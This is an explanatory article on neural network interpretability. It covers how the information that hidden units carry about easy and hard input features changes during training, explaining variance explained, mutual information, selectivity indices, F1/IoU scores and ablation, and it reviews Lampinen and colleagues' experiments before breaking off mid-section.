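# How the information that individual hidden units carry about input features changes during neural network training

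## What does it mean for a hidden unit to carry information about a feature, and how is it measured?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs are close to the ones its designers want. Between the input and the output, the network computes many intermediate values, each produced by a hidden unit, or neuron. At the start of training, a unit's value depends on the input in an arbitrary way. By the end, it depends strongly on some properties of the input and hardly at all on others. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, including which properties a unit comes to depend on first and whether it continues to depend on them.

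Neuroscientists have long asked similar questions about single cells in the visual cortex. Artificial networks are easier to study. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that a researcher can record every unit's response to every image in the training set. Unlike a brain, a network can also be saved at any point during training and examined again later.

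### Units, layers and training

A network's units come in layers. Units in the first layer compute their values from the raw input, and units in each later layer compute theirs from the values in the layer before. A typical unit multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

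Here x₁ to xₙ are the incoming values, w₁ to wₙ the weights, b the constant (the bias) and φ the nonlinear function. A common choice for φ is the rectifier, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. Without a nonlinear φ, the network could compute only linear functions of its input, however many layers it had. The value h that a unit takes on an input is its activation on that input.

Convolutional networks, which process images, apply each small set of weights at every position in the image to produce a map of activations. Researchers call this map a channel and usually treat it as one unit, often by averaging its activations over positions.

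Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function turns the gap between its outputs and the correct answers into a single number, L. Calculus then gives the gradient: for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size, or learning rate, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Nobody assigns a role to any unit along the way. To see how roles develop, researchers save copies of the weights at intervals, known as checkpoints, and run one fixed set of inputs through each copy. The result is a record of every unit's activations at every stage.

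*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) contains the most detailed record of this kind for a small network. The network had hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. They followed each of the 64 units in the last hidden layer while the network learned one easy and one hard feature.

They define a feature as the result of applying some function f to the input I. For example, whether a sentence contains the words *to be or not to be* is a feature of that sentence. For an input made of bits, their easy feature copies one bit, f(I) = A. Their hard feature is a parity, f(I) = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which equals 1 when an odd number of the four bits are ones. Parity is hard because flipping any one of the four bits flips the answer. If the bits are random, someone who knows three of them can guess the parity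 no better than someone who knows none.

A hidden unit is also a function of the input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) starts from this view and counts as a unit any single number that a network computes from its input, whether one neuron, one channel or a weighted combination of neurons. What a unit encodes is then a matter of how its value, h(I), varies with the feature's value, f(I), over some set of inputs, and the answer depends on which inputs are chosen. If every dog in a photo collection is brown, a unit that depends only on brownness will carry information about dogs in that collection and may carry none in another. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by building datasets in which the features were statistically independent.

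### Carrying, being selective and being used

Statements such as "this unit encodes German" run together claims that need separate evidence.

A unit *carries information* about a feature if knowing the unit's activation improves a guess at the feature's value. This only requires correlation in a broad sense, which is easy to satisfy. Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear readout from the penultimate layer of an untrained network recovers the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy on new inputs. The random weights had spread the input bit across the layer, but the network had not yet learned to use it.

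A unit is *selective* for a feature if it depends on that feature much more than on others. Selectivity therefore depends on which other features are considered. A unit can carry a lot of information about one feature without being selective for any, if it carries as much about five others.

The network *uses* the unit for the feature if changing the unit's activation changes what the network outputs about that feature. Establishing this requires intervening on the unit, not just recording its activation.

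A network can use a unit to compute a feature even if that unit alone carries no information about the feature. Suppose one unit in an early layer holds a bit a, another holds a bit b, and later layers compute whether the two differ. Neither unit alone carries information about the answer, because the bits are equally likely to match or differ whatever the value of either one. But if an experimenter freezes either unit, the network can no longer compute the answer.

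### Variance explained

The measure that Lampinen and colleagues rely on asks how much of a unit's variation a feature predicts. Take a feature with two values, 0 and 1, each on half of the inputs. Let μ₁ be the unit's mean activation on inputs where the feature is 1, and μ₀ its mean where the feature is 0. For someone who knows only the feature's value, the best guess at the activation (the one with the least squared error) is the mean for that class. Raw variance explained is the variance of these guesses. The overall mean lies halfway between μ₁ and μ₀, so every guess lies half the gap away from it, and squaring gives

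raw variance explained = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / 4.

Dividing by the unit's total variance at the same moment gives a proportion between 0 and 1:

share of variance = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (4 · Var(h)).

The share equals the squared Pearson correlation between the unit and the feature. Raw variance depends on the scale of the unit's activations, so if they all double, the raw variance quadruples but the share doesn't change.

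The 4 in these formulas applies only to balanced features. When a feature is 1 on a fraction π of inputs, raw variance explained is π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)². The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 at π = 0.5 but 0.09 at π = 0.1, so a rare feature with the same gap between class means explains only 36% as much variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that features present in 10% of the data explained less of the layer's variance than equally difficult features present in half of it. They suggest that the frequent features in effect receive more gradient updates and so are learned earlier. That may well be right, but the smaller π(1 − π) for rare features would account for some of the difference by itself.

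For a whole layer, Lampinen and colleagues add up the explained variance of all units and divide by the sum of their total variances. The result is an average of the single-unit shares, weighted by each unit's variance, so a few high-variance units can determine it.

### Mutual information

Variance explained detects only differences between class means. For example, if a unit is 0 when a feature is absent and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present, both class means are zero. The variance explained is therefore also zero, even though the activation completely determines the feature's value.

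Mutual information covers such cases. It measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the feature:

I(h; f) = Σ p(h, f) · log₂ [ p(h, f) / (p(h) · p(f)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of activation and feature value, and p stands for how often each occurs. The unit of measurement is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. A balanced two-valued feature contains exactly one bit, so a unit carries between 0 and 1 bit about it. In the example just given the answer is 1. Stretching or shifting the unit's scale makes no difference.

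Because mutual information counts any kind of relation, a unit that gives every distinct input a slightly different activation strictly carries complete information about every feature, since the exact value identifies the input. Yet reading a parity from such a unit would require a lookup table. Researchers therefore sort activations into coarse bins, or use an estimator that has a similar effect, and the result depends somewhat on the coarseness. Variance explained avoids this problem because it counts only a simple relation between unit and feature.

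Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, use mutual information to look for units tied to medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They rescale the mutual information to lie between 0 and 1 and call it saliency. They define a unit's selectivity for a diagnosis as its saliency for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the diagnoses considered. They note that considering fewer diagnoses yields higher selectivity. With only one diagnosis, any unit with nonzero saliency would have a selectivity of 1.

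### The class selectivity index

Work on image classifiers mostly uses a different index, which compares a unit's favourite class with the rest. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, write it as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, μ_rest its mean on all other classes, and ε a tiny constant. They apply it after a rectifier, so activations are never negative and the index runs from 0 (the same mean for every class) to 1 (silence on all classes but one). An index of 0.5 means that the favourite class has three times the mean of the rest, and 0.9 means nineteen times.

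A unit that responds nineteen times as strongly to one class as to the others on average, which gives it an index of 0.9, can still be a poor detector of that class. Gale and colleagues measured units in AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 output classes, on the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. In one of its last hidden layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had an index above 0.9. One unit favoured Monarch butterflies, with an index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly were Monarchs. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 of them. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to the point that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs.

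Base rates explain the last figure. Even if only one in ten non-Monarch images passes the threshold, that is about 72,000 images, compared with at most 1,241 Monarchs. Mean activations and lists of top images don't show this. The unit carries information about Monarchs and responds more strongly to them on average, but it would be useless on its own for detecting them.

Papers also use similar names for different measures. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also defines a "class selectivity index", but computes it from the labels of the images that excite a unit most, weighted by how strongly each image excites it. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) divides the difference between two class means by the sum of the two standard deviations, which penalises overlap between the classes in a way the index above does not.

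### One-unit classifiers and overlap scores

Detection can also be the starting point: treat the unit as a classifier and grade it. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, did this for units that respond to German text in Pythia 70M, a small public language model with many saved checkpoints. For each unit they collected 10,000 activations on German and 10,000 on English text, fitted a single threshold on 16,000 of these, and tested it on the remaining 4,000. Their grade is the F1 score. Precision is the fraction of "German" verdicts that are correct, recall is the fraction of German examples that the classifier catches, and

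F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect unit scores 1. The baseline on balanced data is 0.67, because a classifier that answers "German" every time has precision 0.5 and recall 1.

For images with labels on every pixel, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, measure overlap instead. They find the level that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, mark those positions as the unit's active region, and compare this region with the pixels that carry the label of a concept such as "lamp" or "wheel":

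IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them).

Zhou and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when the intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. Fixing the active region at 0.5% of positions also limits the IoU a unit can reach. For a concept that covers 10% of positions, the maximum is 0.05, which requires the active region to fall entirely inside the concept.

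IoU and F1 look different and are almost the same thing. When both compare the same two sets, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so they always rank units in the same order, as Oikarinen and colleagues prove. (Their "precision" and "recall" are the reverse of the usual ones, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. F1 and IoU come out the same either way.)

Oikarinen and colleagues also put 18 such scores through two sanity checks. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random, then separately doubled the number of labels by adding false ones. A sound score should drop in both cases. Correlation, F1, IoU and two other scores passed. The plain difference between mean activations failed, because it dropped noticeably for only about 60% of the real units they tested when half the labels were deleted. It failed mainly on concepts that few inputs contain, so the problem is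 a concern when using class means for one class among a thousand, but much less so for balanced bits and parities.

### Ablation

All the measures so far are records of what goes together with what. To test use, researchers ablate the unit: they fix its activation at a constant and see what the network loses,

ablation effect = loss with the unit fixed − loss with the unit intact.

When a unit's output is replaced with a constant, the choice of constant matters. Ranadive and colleagues set channels to zero, but this can disturb later layers even when a unit carries no information. For example, a unit that outputs 5 on every input carries no information, but later layers have adjusted to the 5, so setting it to zero disturbs them. Fixing the unit at its mean avoids this. Quirke and colleagues fixed their German units at their mean activation on English text, which removes the signal that the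 text is German but keeps the constant part.

They found 229 units that at some point in training distinguished German from English with an F1 above 0.85. For most of them, ablation had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions of either language. Unit 669 in layer 3 stood out because ablating it raised the loss on German text by more than 10% in the fully trained model. A high F1 score therefore shows that a unit carries information about the language, but not that the model uses it.

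Class selectivity is also a poor guide to how much a network relies on a unit. Ranadive and colleagues silenced channels one after another in a fully trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, either starting with the most class-selective channels or in random order. Removing the selective channels did less damage than removing random ones through most of the network, except in the last block of layers, where it did more.

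A unit can carry information about a feature even if ablating it has little effect. If ten units carry the same signal, removing any one of them may barely change the network's performance, so ablating them one at a time will make all ten seem unimportant. The loss is also an average, which can obscure an effect on a specific feature, so in a network with several outputs it makes sense to measure the effect on each feature separately.

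A network can also rely on a feature that accounts for little of the variance in its hidden units. Lampinen and colleagues took one trained network and computed the difference between its average penultimate-layer activity when a feature was present and when it was absent. They then shifted the layer's activity along that direction. Shifts along the easy feature's direction could flip the network's answer about the easy feature on every test input without changing any answer about the hard feature. Shifts along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, unless they were extremely large. The hard feature accounted for far less variance, but a much smaller shift was enough to flip the answers about it. These shifts acted on weighted combinations of units, and some researchers hold that features are represented by such combinations and not by single units.

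### A unit that carries an easy and a hard feature at once

A small example lets us check all of these measures by hand. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1 at random, and the unit computes max(0, a + b). The easy features are a and b. The hard feature is their product, the two-bit version of parity, which is +1 when a and b match and −1 when they differ.

| a | b | a·b | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
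| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The unit's mean is 0.5 and its variance 0.75. When a = +1 the unit averages 1, and when a = −1 it averages 0, so the raw variance that a explains is (1 − 0)²/4 = 0.25, a third of the total. By symmetry b explains a third as well. The product gives the same numbers again: the unit averages 1 over the two rows where a·b = +1, and 0 over the two where it is −1. The reason is visible if one rewrites the unit as a sum,

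max(0, a + b) = ½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab,

which holds for all four rows. The rectifier has created a product term that was nowhere in the weights, and given it exactly as much variance as each of the original bits.

The unit's uncertainty is 0.81 bits, since it is 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Once a is known, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit if a = +1 and 0 if a = −1, an average of 0.5 bits. The unit therefore carries 0.31 bits about a, and the same calculation gives 0.31 bits for b and for the product. These add up to 0.93 bits, more than the unit's total of 0.81, because the three features are not jointly independent. Any two are independent of each other, but together they determine the third, so the sum counts some information more than once. By contrast, the variance shares add up to exactly 1.

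The class selectivity index is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, its maximum, for a, for b and for the product, so the unit appears perfectly selective for all three. As a classifier for a = +1, the unit has perfect precision because it fires only when a = +1, but it detects only half of those cases. Its F1 is 0.67, no better than always answering yes, and its IoU is 0.5.

The network may use a unit for only part of the information it carries. If later layers can also get a and b from other units, they can compute 2h − 1 − a − b, which equals the product ab. In a network that does this, the unit serves only the hard feature, and the next layer cancels the two-thirds of its variance that comes from the easy features, a and b.

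### A unit whose easy signal grows while its easy share falls

During training everything about a unit can change, including its overall scale, and then the choice between raw variance and share decides what the history looks like. Consider a unit

h = p·Easy + q·Hard + noise,

where Easy and Hard are independent and each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise, which stands for everything else that moves the unit, has variance 1. The raw variance explained by Easy is p², that explained by Hard is q², and the total is p² + q² + 1. Early in training p = 1 and q = 0. Later p = 2 and q = 2.

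| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2 | 9 |
| Raw variance, Easy | 1 | 4 |
| Share of variance, Easy | 50% | 44% |
| Easy, divided by late total | 11% | 44% |
| Raw variance, Hard | 0 | 4 |
| Share of variance, Hard | 0% | 44% |

Whether the unit has gained or lost information about the easy feature depends on the measure. The raw variance due to Easy quadruples, but its share of the total variance falls from 50% to 44%. The gap between the unit's two class means for Easy has doubled, from 2 to 4, so anything that reads the unit with fixed weights receives an easy signal twice as large. But Easy is slightly harder to read for an observer who sees only this unit, because the hard feature now moves the activation just as much. If a later layer can get the value of Hard from another unit and subtract it, the easy signal has size 2 against noise of size 1, which is clearer than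 before.

Neither measure is enough on its own. Raw variance can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. With a rectifier, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights quadruples every raw variance but leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect the share, but the share can fall merely because something else in the unit has grown. To say that "the unit lost the easy feature", one needs to show that the raw variance fell, or at least that the share fell with no new signal to account for it.

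### Where measurements go wrong

The fourth row of the table shows another choice, the divisor. In their main learning curves, Lampinen and colleagues divide the variance explained at every checkpoint by the total at the end of training. Because this divisor is constant, the curves keep the shape of the raw ones, and the early values look small because the layer as a whole varied little then. In an appendix they divide by the current total instead. The broad pattern stays the same, but the early dynamics become visible, and the easy feature already explains more than the hard one before any training. For the 64 single units they plot raw variance. Anyone comparing curves across papers, or even across figures in one paper, has to check the divisor first.

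Scores can also be negative, because the class means are estimated on one set of inputs and scored on another. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction error to the total variance. Suppose a unit has no real relation to a feature, but the two class means happen to differ by 0.2 in the first set. The predictions then miss the true mean by 0.1 in each direction, the error exceeds the total variance by 0.01, and the score falls just below zero. A slightly negative score means that no information was detected. Lampinen and colleagues plot their single-unit curves on a logarithmic axis, which cannot show zero or negative values, so they omit these points, and a gap in a curve means that no signal was detected, not that a measurement is missing. Scoring on the same inputs used to estimate the means would remove the negative values, but it would make every unit appear to carry a little information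 about every feature.

Some units are dead: their incoming sum is negative on every input, so the rectifier always returns zero. The share of variance for such a unit is zero divided by zero. In the class selectivity index, Ranadive and colleagues add a constant ε of one millionth so that a dead unit scores 0 rather than being undefined. An active unit that responds equally to all classes also scores 0. A nearly dead unit can score close to 1. If its mean is 0.001 on a single class and zero elsewhere, its index is 0.999, even though the signal may be far too weak to matter. It helps to report the raw variance next to any ratio.

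When researchers search many units for interesting ones, the best will look good by luck. With 64 units and two features there are 128 pairs to test, and at the usual 5% level about six would pass even if no unit carried information about either feature. Larger searches produce more of these false positives. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) searched 2,304 units of TabPFN for the one most closely tied to a single diagnosis, on each of four prediction tasks. For one task, the top unit had the highest possible score on their measure of association, but the measure ranks units against each other, so some unit has to come top. After correction for the size of the search, the results for that task and one other were compatible with chance, while the remaining two held up.

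*ConceptTracer* uses shuffling to check whether a unit's score could be due to chance. Knauer and colleagues randomly reassign the diagnoses among patients, recompute all the scores, record the highest, and repeat. A unit counts only if its score on the real data beats those high scores from the shuffled data. Fewer than 1% of units did so for both saliency and selectivity. Chance also affects measurements of change during training. Units chosen for having the highest scores at the last checkpoint owe part of those scores to luck, so their scores will tend to rise towards that checkpoint. Choosing units on one set of inputs and measuring them on another removes most of this effect.

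A unit's number identifies it within a single training run but not across runs. Within a run, each step changes unit 12's weights only slightly, so it can be followed from initialisation to the end, however much its behaviour changes. The numbering itself is arbitrary, because if two units in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 64 units can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ such ways. Random initial weights determine which unit starts out closer to which feature, so unit 12 in one run is no more likely to correspond to unit 12 in another than to any other unit. Researchers can still look for corresponding units by comparing their behaviour, for instance by correlating their activations on the same inputs. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, in which many units in differently initialised networks converged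 on the same representations. Otherwise, researchers have to compare runs statistically, for example by counting how many units in each run carry the hard feature at the end, or measuring what fraction of those units carried the easy one first.

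## What happens to each unit while a network learns an easy and a hard feature?

Lampinen and colleagues followed the 64 last-layer units of one network through training. The units that carried the strongest signal about the easy feature early on also ended up with the strongest signal about the hard feature. They kept the easy signal, which grew many times larger while the network was learning the hard feature.

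### The network and its two outputs

The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with four hidden layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and applies a leaky rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative sums by 0.01, so a unit whose sum is always negative still varies slightly with the input. The network has two outputs, one for each feature. Each output takes a weighted sum of the 64 units in the last hidden layer and converts it into a probability that its feature equals 1.

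The input contains the easy bit, the four parity bits and many bits of random noise. The main text of the paper gives the input length as 32 bits, but the appendix gives 64. According to the appendix, the easy bit also appeared in four input positions in the main experiments, to match the number of inputs behind the parity. Lampinen and colleagues checked that this copying made little difference. A longer input makes the four parity bits harder to find, since there are 35,960 ways to choose four bits out of 32 and 635,376 out of 64.

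The training set contained 4,096 examples, and every gradient descent step used all of them, with a learning rate of 0.001. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit strings, so nearly every test string was new to the network, and it could not have answered correctly by memorising the training set.

The two features were independent, each was 1 on half of the examples, and each determined exactly one output. Both outputs were computed from a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. Because the two features have equivalent roles in the task, any difference in how strongly that layer represents them must come from how the network computes or learns them.

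### The layer as a whole

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard feature much later. By the end, it answered every test question about either feature correctly, and the test loss for each was approaching zero. Even so, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature for around 5%.

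The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it. It grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. The hard feature gained variance at the same time, but the easy feature gained more, so learning the hard feature widened the gap between them. These curves are averages over ten training runs.

A principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, shows the imbalance clearly. Along the top two directions, the activity forms two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one network's activity, its outputs were still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, and it needed at least four components to do better on the hard one. They also trained networks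 on the same hard feature together with two, three or four easy ones. Each additional easy feature moved the hard feature down one place in the ranking of components by variance.

### The 64 units

The single-unit analysis covers one training run. Lampinen and colleagues took snapshots of the network at seven points, chosen by its test-set performance. For each snapshot, they plotted how much of each unit's variance the features explained. The last column of the table gives the highest mark on that plot's axis, which only roughly indicates the largest value.

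| Step | Test performance | Top of the variance axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Untrained | 0.003 |
| 500 | Easy feature reaches 95% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | Easy feature reaches 100% | 0.06 |
| 27,000 | Hard feature begins to improve | 2 |
| 42,250 | Hard feature reaches 95% | 20 |
| 43,500 | Hard feature reaches 100% | 30 |
| 69,000 | End of training | 50 |

The largest values were about a thousandth of their eventual size when the network first answered every easy test question correctly. Most of the variance in the trained layer therefore arose after the network had learned the easy feature, as judged by any behavioural test.

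The variance explained by the features grew much more in some units than in others. It ended up in the tens in the most active units, but in at least eight of the 64, no feature ever explained as much as 0.01, judging by the axes of the individual plots.

Lampinen and colleagues report that the units that finished with the most variance due to the hard feature were also those that initially had the most variance due to the easy one. As the network learned the hard feature, the variance due to the easy feature increased in these units. At the end, most units therefore still carried more signal about the easy feature than about the hard one, including most of those that had acquired a signal about the hard feature.

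Only some of the units that were selective for the easy feature early on acquired a hard signal at all. A few units followed a different course. They had started with at least as much signal about the four hard input bits as about the easy bit, and they became somewhat more selective for the hard inputs as training went on. (A signal about the four bits is not yet a signal about their parity. A unit that simply copies W carries plenty of the first and none of the second.)

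Many units also carried a noticeable signal about inputs unrelated to either feature, or about combinations of the relevant bits that the network did not need to output. These signals grew too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the irrelevant bits may have been weakly correlated with a feature by chance, or that the growth was a side effect of the learning dynamics. Chance correlations in a sample of 4,096 are typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so any such correlations would have been small.

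This is evidence that units can start to encode a harder feature without a drop in the raw variance due to the easy feature they encoded first. The single-unit plots do not directly show whether the easy feature's share of these units' variance rose or fell.

The evidence for this result is limited. It comes from one layer of one network, and Lampinen and colleagues describe the pattern from plots. They don't report the correlation between a unit's early easy variance and its final hard variance, or how many units followed each course. They also use raw variance, which depends on a unit's scale. A unit with large incoming weights will tend to have more variance for every feature throughout training, so it will rank higher for the easy feature early on and for the hard feature later. Some of the reported link could come from such differences in scale. Comparing units by the share of their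 variance that each feature explains would help show whether it does.

The 2025 follow-up repeats the single-unit finding and adds that the easy feature dominates most clearly in the most active units, but it draws on the same experiments. No independent group appears to have published a replication. Lampinen and colleagues have released a short notebook that demonstrates the basic result, so repeating the analysis over many runs would be easy. Experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel on a related task suggest instead that separate groups of units carry the two features.

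Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on six hard features of increasing complexity and found that more complex features tended to produce sparser representations, meaning that fewer units accounted for most of the response. They think the single-unit result helps explain this, because if only a subset of the units ever picks up the hard signal, that signal will be concentrated in fewer units than the easy one.

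### Learning order and the many ways to compute a parity

The easy feature might dominate because the network learns it first, or because of something about easy features themselves. Lampinen and colleagues separated these possibilities by training some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it well, then adding the easy one. The hard feature started with more variance, but the easy feature quickly overtook it. The final gap was smaller than with simultaneous training, but still substantial. Pretraining on the easy feature changed very little, since the network learns it first anyway.

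The rest of the gap has to do with how variance explained treats a nonlinear feature. A network can compute a parity from intermediate results that are not themselves parities. As Lampinen and colleagues note, a natural way to compute the parity of four bits is to add them up first. Let s be the number of ones among the four bits, and suppose that four units each check whether s has reached a certain level:

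parity = [s ≥ 1] − [s ≥ 2] + [s ≥ 3] − [s ≥ 4],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An output can read the parity from these four units with no errors, just by adding and subtracting. Yet knowing the parity tells one little about any single unit. The unit for s ≥ 2, for example, is on for 7 of the 8 even patterns and 4 of the 8 odd ones. Using the formulas for variance explained, the parity accounts for about 16% of the variance of this unit and of the unit for s ≥ 3, and about 7% for each of the other two. Over all four units together it accounts for exactly one seventh. The remaining six sevenths also belongs to the computation of the parity, but a measure that looks only at the parity's final value does not count it.

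To count this hidden part, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance the four bits' 16 possible patterns explained. In the example, the patterns explain all of the variance. In the real networks, this larger measure did not close the gap when both features were trained together. When they combined it with pretraining on the hard feature, the gap disappeared, and for some hard features it reversed slightly. An easy feature needs no correction, because knowing its value is the same as knowing the bit behind it.

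So the easy feature leads the hard one for at least two reasons. The network starts learning it earlier, and the hard feature's contribution is spread over intermediate results that take different forms in different networks. Because of this spread, a unit in the single-unit plots may help compute the parity even if almost none of its variance is due to the parity.

### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

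The pattern persisted under many changes to the MLP. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features of different difficulty at once, the easier a feature was, the more variance it explained. Deeper networks showed larger gaps. Layer width had little effect, and the pattern was similar when they replaced the rectifier with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

The effect of dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step to discourage the network from depending on any single one, varied with the training method. Under plain gradient descent, the easy feature dominated with or without dropout. Under Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, moderate dropout led to a slight bias towards the hard feature. This reversal appeared only at convergence, after very long training. The easy feature was still dominant earlier,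 when the network could already identify the hard one quite well. Measurements from the middle and end of training would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which feature the layer represents more strongly.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to answer several questions about a string of letters. In the last layer before the outputs, simpler features again explained more variance, and so did features the network had to report earlier in its sequence of answers. For strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature explained the most variance just before the outputs, but nesting depth explained the most at the end of the encoder, the part that processes the input. With English sentences, the number of possible answers also mattered. Just before the outputs, a noun's identity, which can take many values, explained far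 more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

The clearest exception comes from image networks. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to report all three. Colour is the easiest, since one pixel is enough to determine it. In an ordinary convolutional network, colour explained the most variance at the final pooling layer, where the network averages its activity over positions in the image. In ResNets, which have extra connections that add a layer's input to its output, shape explained the most. Yet these networks also learned colour first and shape last. Colour explained the most variance for a short time early in training, before shape overtook it.

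The reversal weakened when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the ten-way questions with yes-or-no questions. When they also added two irrelevant objects to each picture, colour and texture became stronger than shape again. They suggest that the additional connections may favour features that require combining information from a large area. Adding such connections to the MLPs did not produce a similar shift between the easy and hard features.

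Photographs are a more realistic test, but they give researchers much less control because nobody knows in advance which features the network will learn. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), by Thomas Fel and colleagues, including Lampinen and Hermann, examined a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Simpler features dominated early in training, and more complex ones emerged gradually. The complex features also tended to have less influence on the network's decisions. The order of learning matches that in the MLPs, but these results don't show what happens to the signal an individual unit carries early in training.

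### A weak signal that works

The network can rely on the hard feature even though that feature accounts for only a small share of the variance. In the intervention described earlier, Lampinen and colleagues flipped the answers about one feature at a time. This confirmed that the outputs used the signals they had been measuring, at least in the one trained network they tested.

The layer's average activity shifts between inputs that have a feature and inputs that don't. For a balanced feature, the raw variance explained across the whole layer is a quarter of the squared length of this shift. If the easy feature explains ten times as much variance as the hard one, its shift is about √10, or 3.2, times as long. The network answers both questions equally well, so the hard output has to be more sensitive to changes along the direction of its own, shorter shift. This is why a small push was enough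 to flip the hard answers. Lampinen and colleagues note that this sensitivity may also make the hard feature less robust to disturbances.

The imbalance can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activity of networks that had already learned both features. The new label depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. When both features predicted the label only weakly, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became better predictors, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one.

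### An earlier experiment in which the easy signal declined

The easy signal does not always grow. In *What shapes feature representations?*, the direct precursor of the 2024 study, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained an MLP with the same hidden layers on an easy and a hard feature of 32 bits. But this network had only one output, and both features predicted the same label imperfectly. In the experiment they followed over time, the easy feature matched the label in 65% of the examples and the hard feature in 90%. They measured how accurately a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover each feature.

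Before training, the classifier recovered the easy feature about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and could not recover the hard one. Early in training, recovery of the easy feature rose sharply, as did the network's use of it. Both then declined as the network learned the hard feature, although neither fell to chance. These results are averages over five runs.

An ideal learner would also show some of this decline in use. The two features were independent given the label, so the best strategy is to add the evidence from each. Measured as log odds, the easy feature contributes ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 and the hard feature ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. An ideal network's answer would therefore follow the hard feature whenever the two disagree, though the easy feature could still affect its confidence. But this cannot explain why the easy feature became harder to recover from the hidden layer,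 which suggests that training weakened or obscured the signal itself.

The most obvious difference from the 2024 study is the shared label. With one label, the hard feature can replace the easy one, whereas a network with separate outputs still needs the easy feature for its own output, whatever it learns about the parity. The two studies also measured different things, recovery by a classifier in one and variance explained in the other, and a signal can grow while becoming harder to recover. The contrast therefore suggests that the shared label matters, but it does not isolate the label's effect.

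The hard feature did not always replace the easy one, even when both predicted the same label. When Hermann and Lampinen made the easy feature 80% predictive and left the hard one at 90%, the network relied mainly on the easy feature. They also trained image networks to classify objects by colour, shape or texture. Training made the feature that a network had to report easier to recover. It usually made the other two harder to recover, though they could still be recovered. What happens to an early signal seems to depend largely on how useful it is for the task.

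They also trained a network with a separate output for each feature, as in the later study. Its activity closely resembled that of a network trained on a highly predictive easy feature, even though it could also output the hard feature. This was an early sign of the dominance that the 2024 study measured.

### Why might the easy signal keep growing?

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the late growth of the easy signal to "some cooperative pressure" but do not test what causes that pressure. They also cite Morwani and colleagues, who suggest that some biases in what networks represent come from a tendency towards maximum-margin solutions, which keep correctly classified examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one could be right.

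One possibility is that the loss keeps rewarding a stronger easy signal after accuracy has reached 100%. Let m be the margin, the amount by which an output's sum favours the correct answer. The loss on that example and the strength of the push to increase the margin are

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)),  push = 1 / (1 + e^m).

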